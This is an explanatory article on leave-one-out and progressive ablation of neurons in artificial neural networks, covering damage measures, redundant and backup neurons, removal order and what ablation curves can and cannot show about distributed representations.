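# Leave-one-out and progressive ablation: testing whether a group of neurons jointly carries a distributed representation

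## Neurons, ablation and distributed representation

Leave-one-out ablation and progressive ablation test what a group of neurons in an artificial neural network does. In both, a researcher disables neurons in a trained network, runs it again and measures how much its output worsens. Leave-one-out ablation disables the group's neurons one at a time, leaving every other neuron intact. Progressive ablation disables them in sequence without restoring any, until the whole group is off. Often, disabling any single neuron has little effect, but disabling the whole group has a large one. Researchers tend to take this result as a sign of a distributed representation, and they are sometimes right, but the result is not enough evidence on its own. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents something, and each neuron may help represent several things.

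### What a neuron computes, and how to ablate it

An artificial neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

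Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons and one output. Neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), neuron B computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), and the output is 3A + B. On the input (1, 2), A's activation is 2, B's is 1, and the output is 7. To ablate A, a researcher replaces its activation with a value that does not carry its normal signal, such as 0, and recomputes everything downstream without changing the weights. The output drops to 1. Ablating B instead gives 6, so A seems to matter more. On the input (2, 0), the order reverses. The intact output is 8, and it falls to 5 without A and to 3 without B. Because a neuron's effect depends on the input, ablation studies average over many inputs, and their results hold only for the kind of input included in the average.

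Ablation can replace a neuron's activation with values other than zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero ablation with mean ablation and with a misleading "counterfactual" value, which did the most damage.

In a large language model, "neuron" usually refers to a hidden unit of a feed-forward (MLP) layer, one of the two main kinds of layer. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) examined a model with 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) and identified 5,228 that seemed related to grammar. Disabling these neurons, 1.1 percent of the total, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2 percent of the time on average.

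### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions. A local representation uses one unit for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

Four neurons that can each be on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the difference. Under a local code they can stand for four objects: neuron 1 for a cup, neuron 2 for a key, and so on. Under a distributed code that switches on two neurons per object, the same four can stand for six:

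| Object | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shoe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Book | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 together represent the cup. Neither does so alone, since neuron 1, for example, is also on for keys and shoes. Using combinations lets the code represent more objects than it has neurons, but the code can be ambiguous when several objects are present at once. A cup and a spoon together switch on all four neurons, and so do a key and a book.

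A neural code can fall between local and fully distributed. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both extremes in favour of a compact code closer to one neuron per concept. A distributed code can also be confined to one region. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. An ablation study can therefore show that a behaviour depends on a small group of neurons without showing whether the code within that group is local or distributed.

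### From brain lesions to networks

Researchers have long inferred how the brain works from the effects of damage. The physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the nervous system and observed which abilities were lost. According to *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, he assigned movement to the cerebellum and perception, memory and will to the hemispheres, and in 1824 he proposed equipotentiality within the hemispheres, meaning that one part can do the work of another. Later clinical cases suggested that different parts of the hemispheres have different functions. Broca's patients lost fluent speech but kept much of their comprehension, while Wernicke's could speak but understood little. Inferring separate functions from such a pair of deficits relies on what the psychologist Martha Farah named the locality assumption, that the mind's tasks are divided among subsystems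 that interact only to a limited degree (Medler et al., 2005).

The psychologist Karl Lashley looked for where a rat's cortex stores a learned habit, and largely failed to find it. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that small lesions caused no symptoms or brief ones, and that in some experiments memory loss grew with the amount of tissue destroyed and hardly depended on its location. He thought that either the cells specialised for the habit are scattered widely and evenly, or no cells are specialised for it. He leaned towards the second explanation, though the amnesia results fit both. The results may also have depended more on location than he thought. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, re-sorted the rats in Lashley's maze data by the location of the lesion as well as its size. Among those missing 11.6 to 14.9 percent of the cortex,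 the five with clear damage to the parieto-occipital region made significantly more errors after the operation, and the four with little or no damage there did not. Comparing the rats by lesion size alone had hidden this difference, although the groups were very small. Lesions of under 5 percent in the same region had no visible effect, so the amount of tissue destroyed also mattered.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, whereas in an artificial network a researcher can ablate any neuron and record how all the others respond. Early connectionists disabled units at random and found that performance tended to decline gradually, which they called graceful degradation, as Millière and Buckner (2024) recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.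 Later studies selected what to ablate instead of removing units at random. Some still use the older term "lesion". *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) "lesions" selected connection weights rather than neurons and compares the outcome with that of random removal.

### Measuring the damage

The damage d(S) from ablating a set of neurons S is the amount by which a chosen measure worsens compared with the intact network. If the measure is accuracy, d(S) is the intact network's accuracy minus its accuracy with S ablated. If the measure is an error, d(S) is the error with S ablated minus the intact network's error. A negative value means the network did better without the neurons. Ablating nothing does no damage, so d(∅) = 0. For a group G, d({i}) is the damage from ablating neuron i alone, and d(G) is the damage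 from ablating the whole group.

The number depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a language model has to complete "The capital of France is". Intact, it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, "Berlin" 0.1 and a third option 0.1. After an ablation the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Five common measures then give these values, with natural logarithms throughout:

| Measure | What it records | Intact | Ablated | d(S) |
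|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which the top-ranked answer is right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | Negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | Exponential of the average loss; roughly, the number of equally likely options left open | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Logit difference | Raw score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one | 2.08 | 0.22 | 1.86 |
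| KL divergence | How far the whole output distribution has moved from the intact one | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Accuracy does not change, because "Paris" is still the top answer. A second ablation of the same size might move "Berlin" above it, and all of the measured damage would then appear at once. So a report that single neurons "do nothing" may only mean that ablating any one of them is not enough to change the top answer. KL divergence is convenient because it does not require a right answer, but it grows whenever the output changes, so it does not distinguish improvement from damage.

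Published studies measure ablation damage on different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports accuracy drops in percentage points. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) set groups of neurons in the Llama-3.1-8B model to zero and recorded the change in perplexity, which was negligible for randomly selected neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses mean KL divergence over 100 prompts to score every subset of several small groups of neurons, including all 512 subsets of a group of nine. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000) divided the damaged network's performance by the intact network's, which expresses the damage as a share of the original performance.

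Averaging accuracy across classes can also hide a neuron's effect on one class. Barrett and colleagues review experiments on image classifiers in which removing a single neuron usually had little impact on overall accuracy, and a neuron's preference for one class of image was a poor predictor of its importance. When researchers instead measured the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, they found a weak but significant relation between selectivity and importance. Some highly selective neurons were critical for their class, though many were unimportant.

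### What should happen when neurons go missing

If a content is spread over a group of neurons G, researchers usually expect the behaviour to change little when any single neuron i is removed (a small d({i})) and a lot when the whole group is removed (a large d(G)). Each neuron supplies only a fraction of the pattern, so the rest of the network can still use what remains when one is missing, but removing the whole group leaves no pattern to use.

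An early simulation by Hinton and colleagues linked 20 three-letter words to arbitrary "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which helped code many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9 percent of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of these the output was exactly the meaning of another word. Removing a unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words instead of wiping out one word. Adding noise to every connection of the middle layer, which disturbs the whole group without ablating it, reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. When they then retrained the damaged network on most of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out, which they singled out as a signature of distributed representation. This would not happen in a network with a separate unit for each word.

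The four-neuron code above shows how much the expectation leaves open. Suppose that the later layers name whichever object has the pattern closest to the activations they receive, and settle ties at random. With neuron 1 set to zero, a cup arrives as 0100, which is one step away from the patterns for cup, lamp and book, so the answer is right one time in three. Keys and shoes fare the same, and the other three objects arrive undamaged. Accuracy falls by a third. Now suppose instead that the later layers are refitted to the damaged code. The six patterns still differ from one another on the remaining three neurons, so nothing is lost. By symmetry it makes no difference which neurons go, only how many:

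| Neurons ablated | Damage with the original decoder (percentage points of accuracy) | Damage with a refitted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 33 |
| 3 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 | 83 | 83 |

The code is the same in both columns and equally distributed. Only the refitted decoder produces the textbook result, in which any one neuron can be removed without harm but the group is indispensable. An ablation experiment normally leaves the later layers unchanged, so it resembles the first column, unless those layers learned during training to tolerate missing neurons. A large effect from removing one neuron therefore does not prove that a code is local.

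Small single effects and a large group effect also don't establish that a representation is distributed, since other arrangements can produce the same pattern. The simplest is a pair of redundant neurons, such as the "cup" neuron from the local code and an exact copy of it. If either is enough on its own, removing one has no effect and removing both eliminates the representation of the cup, yet the code is still local. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues warned that lesioning one of two highly redundant neurons will not reveal its influence. In a ten-neuron network they built by hand to include such cases, single lesions missed the importance of three neurons.

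## Leave-one-out ablation: what removing one neuron measures

The leave-one-out effect of a neuron i is the single-neuron damage d({i}). To measure it for every neuron in a group G, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Fix the group, the prompts, the measure and the value that will replace an ablated neuron's activation.
2. Run the intact network on all the prompts and record its score.
3. Ablate one neuron in the group, run the network on the same prompts and record how much the score worsens.
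4. Restore that neuron and repeat step 3 with the next one, until the whole group has had its turn.

For a group of k neurons, this takes k + 1 passes through the prompts. The order of testing doesn't matter because step 4 restores each neuron before the next test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat one-at-a-time sweeps like this as a way to explore which components may be involved in a task. To confirm a hypothesis about a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour), they change many components at once.

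### An early example with 20 neurons

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the procedure to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 neurons, and classified 94.64 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. They trained it without biases, so setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero also set its activation to zero. Four of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer show how much single effects can differ:

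| Neuron ablated | Fall in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Falls of more than 80 points for 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rises by 5.7 percent |
| 19 | 11.6 | By far the largest fall is for 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

The figure for neuron 3 is a net loss. Without this neuron, the network recognised more of the 5s but far fewer digits overall. A neuron would have a leave-one-out effect of zero if ablating it corrected as many answers as it made wrong, even if many answers changed.

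Removing any one of neurons 6, 11, 13 and 18 had little effect, and their incoming weights had hardly changed from their random starting values. For both reasons, Meyes and colleagues considered them good candidates for pruning, which means removing neurons permanently to make a network smaller. In 20 more networks, with 400 such neurons in all, removing the neurons whose weights had changed most during training generally did the most damage. The weight measurements therefore supported the idea that the four neurons contributed little, which most ablation studies have to conclude from small effects alone.

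### Three backgrounds for the same removal

The damage from removing a neuron depends on which other neurons are working at the time. Three backgrounds are common.

In the intact network, removing neuron i gives its leave-one-out effect, d({i}).

Ablating neuron i after the rest of the group measures its last-removal effect, d(G) − d(G without i). This effect equals the improvement from restoring i after ablating the whole group.

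The researcher can also ablate all the neurons outside the group in a stated part of the network, and then ablate neuron i as well. If R is the set of neurons ablated first, the extra damage from removing i is d(R ∪ {i}) − d(R).

Even in a group of two neurons, the effect of removing one can differ between these backgrounds. Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on the prompts of interest, that ablation sets an activation to 0, and that a score of 1 means the behaviour is fully intact. If the score is min(1, A + B), each neuron is a backup for the other. Removing A from the intact network leaves the score at 1 because B is still active. If B is already ablated, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0.

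If the score is ReLU(A + B − 1) instead, both neurons are required and the results are reversed. Removing A from the intact network lowers the score from 1 to 0. When B is already off, the score is already 0, so removing A doesn't change it.

For the third background to differ from the first, something outside the group has to matter. Let neuron C, also with an activation of 1, lie outside the group, and let it be able to produce the behaviour without A and B. The table gives the damage from removing A in all three cases:

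| Score | From the intact network | With B already off | With only A and B working |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, A + B) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, ReLU(A + B − 1) + C) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, A has no effect in either of the first two backgrounds, because C alone is enough to produce the group's effect. We have to switch C off to see that neither A nor B has an effect without the other.

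Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to make a similar comparison for activation patching, which replaces an activation with one saved from a run on a different prompt. "Noising" puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, so it resembles leave-one-out ablation. "Denoising" puts a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt. This is closer to the last-removal effect, except that the corruption affects the whole network, not only the group. If a component C works when A or B is present (an OR gate), noising A alone changes nothing, while denoising A alone restores the output. If C needs both (an AND gate), noising A breaks the behaviour and denoising A does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that if an automatic search based on denoising discards each component that seems to have no effect before testing the next,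 it finds at most one of the two inputs to an AND gate, and the order of testing determines which one.

The effect of removing one neuron also varies widely between groups on the same background. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* used the group-only background in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing any one of six neurons that promote suitable words after "an" barely changed the predictions. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

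### Does a small effect mean a small contribution?

Researchers often conclude that a neuron contributes little because removing it does little. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Ablating neuron i hardly changes the score on the tested prompts.
2. The prompts include cases in which i is at work, and the measure is sensitive enough to register the loss of what i supplies.
3. If the behaviour made use of i, it would get worse without i.

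From these it follows that i contributes little to the behaviour.

The experiment establishes the first premise. The second depends on the experiment's design, and can fail if the prompts are too narrow or the measure is too coarse. The third, that a behaviour which uses A would fail without A, is the weakest because it is false whenever a backup exists. In the min(1, A + B) example, A's activation feeds into the score and would be enough to produce the behaviour on its own, yet removing A does no damage.

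This problem also arises in counterfactual theories of causation, which define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If just one of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so on the simple definition neither rock caused the break.

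Neurons can back each other up without being exact copies. Mueller describes two neurons that both excite a third whose response levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activation is σ(6A + 6B − 3), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. With A and B both at 1, the activation is 0.9999. With one of them removed it is 0.953, and with both removed it is 0.047. A leave-one-out test therefore measures a drop of only about 0.05 for each neuron, although removing both lowers the activation by about 0.95. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, a second detects political terms, and both help to predict country names. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, each neuron may look unnecessary. Prompts with only one kind of term would show what each neuron contributes.

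Meyes and colleagues ablated neurons in the digit network's first hidden layer two at a time and found pairs whose joint effect exceeded the sum of their single effects. The excess was largest for neurons 4 and 16. More than half of the 6s were misclassified only when neurons 12 and 19 were both removed. Removing a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the two single removals combined. Without neurons 5 and 10, accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for the single removals.

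Meyes and colleagues took the extra damage as evidence that the network represents some features redundantly. That is plausible, but measuring damage by accuracy could produce the same result without any redundancy. Suppose that on one image of a 6, the network scores the right answer 3 points above the next-highest answer, and that each of two neurons contributes 2 points to this lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the network still gets the image right. Removing both puts the right answer 1 point behind, so the network gets the image wrong. The two contributions add, and the apparent redundancy comes entirely from counting only right and wrong answers. Recording the lead itself would separate the two explanations.

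Testing every pair could also miss redundancy, since three or more neurons can back one another up. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) used a model to predict which combinations of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* are essential for controlling its muscles. It looked for pairs of neurons that are dispensable individually but essential together, and for essential triplets that contain no essential neuron and no such pair. Tests of single neurons and pairs would miss these triplets.

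### Backups that start working after the removal

Two components can act at the same time, like two rocks hitting a bottle together, or one can be a backup that stays inactive until the other fails, which philosophers call preemption. The best-known case in language models involves attention heads, not neurons. Attention heads belong to the other main kind of layer and carry information between positions in the text. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and three "name mover" heads supply much of the signal for that name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that removing all three lowered the logit difference (the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John") by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall of 0.28 from 2.57, or about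 11 percent.

Single removals can mislead a researcher about both sets of heads. The main heads look less important than they are because the backups compensate, and the backups look unimportant because they contribute little while the main heads are working. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports the second effect in ablations of whole groups of heads in the same circuit. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), this kind of self-repair can lead researchers to misjudge what a component did as well as how much it mattered.

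Gong and colleagues proved that it can be impossible to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component by examining components one at a time in the intact network. They constructed a case in which the two have the same activation, small changes to either have the same influence on the output, and ablating either one alone has no effect, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart. Removing the main component first does distinguish them, because ablating the backup then has an effect and ablating the irrelevant component still has none.

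Gong and colleagues measured each candidate's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, then ranked the candidates by how much the effect grew. They tested the ranking on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a score on which 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. Ranking by single ablation in the intact network scored 0.603, and ranking by growth in effect scored 0.941. The latter score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. A researcher therefore needs a good idea of what the main components are before looking for their backups.

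When a component is removed, backups usually compensate for only part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups made up for about 70 percent of it. At that rate, a component whose full contribution is 10 would have a leave-one-out effect of about 3, which is an underestimate but still visible. Mueller adds that when several parts of a network promote the same output, their effects generally add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

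The six "an" neurons in Llama may be such a case, since the group-only predictions hardly change when any one of them is removed. But they are in six different layers, and ablating an earlier one can change the activations of later ones. The small effect of removing one neuron could therefore occur because other neurons already had the same function, because later neurons compensate for the removal, or both.

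Mueller advises researchers to test in the opposite direction as well. Besides ablating a neuron when it is active, they can give it a high activation on a prompt where it is normally inactive and check whether the behaviour appears. This can reveal a neuron that is enough to cause a behaviour, even if another neuron always compensates when it is ablated.

### Does a large effect mean the neuron does the job alone?

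A large effect from removing one neuron is easier to interpret, because it at least shows that the behaviour depends on that neuron under the tested conditions. This is informative because many neurons can be removed without much damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking as many as 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in parts of the feed-forward layers caused no collapse, while masking a handful of critical neurons did cause damage. But a neuron can be necessary for a behaviour without producing it alone.

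In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues tested larger image classifiers than in their earlier experiments, with three convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across an image) and two layers of 512 neurons. Removing small fractions of a layer made so little difference that they reported results for removing half of one. They also compared how strongly each unit responded to a class of image, how selectively it responded, and how much its removal hurt accuracy on that class. These measures picked out different sets of units, and Meyes and colleagues concluded that none of them is a sufficient indicator of importance on its own. They acknowledged that they could not tell from single-unit ablation whether a unit was important by itself or belonged to an important path through the network that the ablation had disrupted. They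 left the search for such paths to future work.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. First, an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Then a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Ablating the neuron destroys the completion, so the neuron has the largest possible leave-one-out effect. Ablating the head also destroys the completion, because the neuron no longer receives the information about "Nobel". Someone who tested only the neuron might conclude that it "stores" the phrase, when it only performs the second step.

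Denoising does not show that the neuron could produce "Prize" without the head, although it makes the neuron look even more self-sufficient. If a researcher runs the model on random words and restores only this neuron's activation from the clean run, the model predicts "Prize" again. But the restored activation already includes the effect of the head's output.

Path patching can distinguish some of these arrangements. It lets a replaced activation affect only one chosen later component, whereas ordinary ablation affects everything downstream. In one network, component A might influence the output only through component B. In another, A might influence the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these networks look identical when a researcher replaces whole components. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to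 the output only in the second network.

A large leave-one-out effect can also overstate a neuron's contribution. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the right answer's score, and the closest rival scores 9.5. Removing any one of the ten lowers the right answer's score to 9, so the model gives the wrong answer. Measured by accuracy, each neuron has the largest possible effect, although it supplies only a tenth of the score. Probabilities can distort effects in a similar way when the top answers have similar scores. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to an answer's raw score, or logit, can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. They generally prefer the logit difference for exploratory work because it reflects partial contributions more evenly.

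It is also unsafe to infer a neuron's effect on the output by following the links of a path. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. In a network, neuron A may strongly affect neuron B, and B may strongly affect the output, while removing A barely changes the output. One possible reason is that A might also trigger something that cancels B's influence.

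A leave-one-out test that measures only the model's output can miss neurons that compute an important intermediate result. Mueller found an example of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. The units tested were features rather than single neurons, where a feature is a pattern of activation extracted by a separately trained network. An earlier analysis had traced the behaviour to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but found nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the measure instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for number sequences in layer 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2.

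## Progressive ablation: removing neurons cumulatively and reading the curve

Progressive ablation, also known as cumulative ablation, starts in the same way as leave-one-out ablation, with a score for the intact network. For a group of n neurons, a researcher then:

1. puts the neurons in an order;
2. ablates the first neuron and records the damage;
3. keeps that neuron off, ablates the next one as well and records the damage again;
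4. continues until the whole group is off.

Progressive ablation produces a curve of damage against the number of ablated neurons, k. Many papers plot the remaining accuracy instead, so their curves fall where a damage curve rises. With large groups, researchers often remove many neurons per step, which saves time but makes it harder to see where a change happened.

### What the steps add up to

A neuron's step is the extra damage recorded when its turn comes. If S₁ is the set containing the first neuron, S₂ the set containing the first two, and so on, the steps add up like this:

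[d(S₁) − d(∅)] + [d(S₂) − d(S₁)] + … + [d(G) − d(Sₙ₋₁)] = d(G)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and d(∅) is 0, so the steps sum to the group's damage for any removal order and any network. Because this follows from arithmetic alone, it is not evidence that each step measures what its neuron contributes.

The first step in the curve is the leave-one-out effect of the first neuron removed, and the last step is the last-removal effect of the final one. Each step in between shows the effect of removing a neuron when some of the others are already gone, and the order determines which ones. Suppose neurons A and B are backups for each other, and losing both lowers performance by 6 points. Neuron C independently contributes another 2 points.

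| Order of removal | A's step | B's step | C's step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

C's step is 2 wherever it comes in the removal order. A and B are interchangeable, but the pair's whole effect appears only when the second of them is removed. A researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that B matters and A does not.

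### Choosing an order

The best order depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the pass counts below, one pass means running the whole set of prompts once, so with 100 prompts each pass is 100 single-prompt runs. The counts for the two ranked orders are based on ranking neurons by their leave-one-out effects. Ranking by activations or gradients (estimates of how sensitive the output is to each neuron) usually takes much less computation.

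| Order | Question | Passes for n neurons | Passes for n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, repeated R times | How well does the network tolerate losing neurons from this group? | R(n − 1) + 2 | 492 with R = 10 |
| Most important first | Does the ranking pick out neurons that matter? | 2n | 100 |
| Least important first | How many neurons can go before performance suffers? | 2n | 100 |
| Greedy, with re-ranking after each step | How few removals are enough to break the behaviour? | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 1,276 |

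You can test a neuron ranking by ablating from the top in one run and from the bottom in another. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) did this in translation and language models, zeroing a growing percentage of neurons from either end of the list. If the ranking is good, starting at the top should reduce performance more.

A curve for randomly chosen groups is a useful third comparison, because removing a large enough group does some damage whatever is in it. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads, not neurons, in 17 language models tested on continuing patterns such as AAABAAA. One ranking put "novelty heads" first, which attend to the element that occurs only once. Removing the top 800 of these from Llama-3.1-70B, about 16 percent of its heads, reduced accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800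 random heads reduced median accuracy to below 50 percent, so the novelty heads were among the least important for the task, although the first result alone would suggest that they made a modest contribution. By contrast, removing heads in order of their estimated effect on the right answer reduced accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did at the worst point of the average curve.

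Pinier and colleagues averaged five random removals at each size. One would not be enough because random sets occasionally include neurons whose removal does a great deal of damage, as *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) removed increasing numbers of random neurons from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to find how many it took to match the damage from removing a small selected group.

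Greedy removal tests every remaining neuron at each step and ablates the one that adds the most damage. This takes a lot of compute for large groups, but a researcher can stop as soon as the behaviour breaks. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used a greedy search on image classifiers trained with 10 percent of their labels deliberately wrong. For one training image at a time, they repeatedly removed the most important neuron until the network changed its answer. (In convolutional networks they removed channels, each of which is one filter's output across the whole image.) Mislabelled images, which a network can only memorise, often needed around five removals, far fewer than correctly labelled ones. The removed neurons were scattered over several layers.

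Maini and colleagues then used a training method that pushes memorisation into neurons chosen in advance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ablating those neurons reduced accuracy on the mislabelled training images from 99 to 3 percent, with little effect on the other images. This supports the idea that a few neurons can hold a memorised answer, although the training method had forced the network to store it that way.

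A greedy search can overestimate how many removals are necessary. In the group of A, B and C, it removes C first, because neither A nor B has any effect alone. It then does at least 6 points of damage only after removing all three, although removing just A and B would have been enough.

### Four arrangements and their curves

Suppose that six neurons all have an activation of 1, that ablation sets an activation to 0, and that m neurons are still active. The behaviour's score could depend on m in many ways, including these four:

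- **Equal additive shares:** the score is m/6.
- **Full backups:** the score is min(1, m), so any one neuron is enough.
- **Jointly required:** the score is ReLU(m − 5), so all six have to work.
- **Majority vote:** the score is 1 if at least four neurons are active, and 0 otherwise.

The neurons within each group are interchangeable, so every order gives the same damage curve:

| Neurons ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
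|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additive shares | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Full backups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jointly required | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Turning off any of the four groups completely does the same damage. As with two neurons, leave-one-out ablation identifies only the jointly required neurons, and last-removal effects identify only the backups. Both tests miss the majority vote because its damage appears only at the third removal. Removing one of the six voters leaves five, which is still a majority, and by the time only one voter is left, the vote has already failed.

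Each of the last three curves can be summarised by how many neurons must be removed to break the behaviour and how many are enough to keep it. For the backups, six must be removed and one is enough. For the jointly required neurons, removing one breaks the behaviour and keeping it takes all six. For the majority vote, three must be removed and four are enough.

### Why a flat curve may suddenly collapse

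A flat stretch followed by a collapse can have several causes. One is redundancy, where the collapse comes when the backups run out. Another is the majority vote, in which no neuron can do another's job alone. The shape can also have causes that have little to do with how the neurons work together.

The shape of the curve depends partly on the measure, because accuracy changes only when the right answer loses its lead. If that lead is 3.5 points and six neurons contribute 1 point each, accuracy on the prompt stays flat for three removals and collapses at the fourth, even though the contributions are additive. Averaging over many prompts can have the opposite effect, because if each prompt fails suddenly but at a different point, the average accuracy declines smoothly.

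The order of removal also affects the curve. Suppose five neurons do nothing and a sixth does everything. Removing the sixth last gives the same curve as six full backups, while removing it first gives the curve of six jointly required neurons. Testing several random orders can reveal the difference, but only if the researcher looks at each curve separately. The chance that the essential neuron is among the first k removed is k/6, so the damage averaged over all orders is 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 and so on, which is also the curve for equal additive shares. The individual curves distinguish these two cases, because equal shares give the same straight line in every order, whereas one essential neuron gives a single jump at a point that depends on the order.

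A quick check is to ablate only the neuron whose removal triggered the collapse, leaving the others intact. If this causes the full drop in performance, the collapse did not depend on the earlier removals. If it causes no drop, the collapse depended on at least some of them. The curve alone cannot show whether later layers also compensated for the earlier removals until too little of the signal remained.

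### Random removal in networks that memorise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used random progressive ablation to compare networks that learn general rules with networks that memorise their training data. They trained image classifiers on data with some, all or none of the labels shuffled. Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can only memorise them. They reasoned that a memorising network has to use more of its capacity, so removing a random unit should be more likely to hurt its performance.

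The researchers tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits from MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on the much larger ImageNet. The units were single neurons in the first network and feature maps (channels) in the other two. They removed units in ten random orders and recorded accuracy on the training images, since a network trained on shuffled labels can't generalise to new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on correct labels, although the curves did not always follow the proportion of labels shuffled. Adding random noise to every unit, instead of removing units, gave the same general result.

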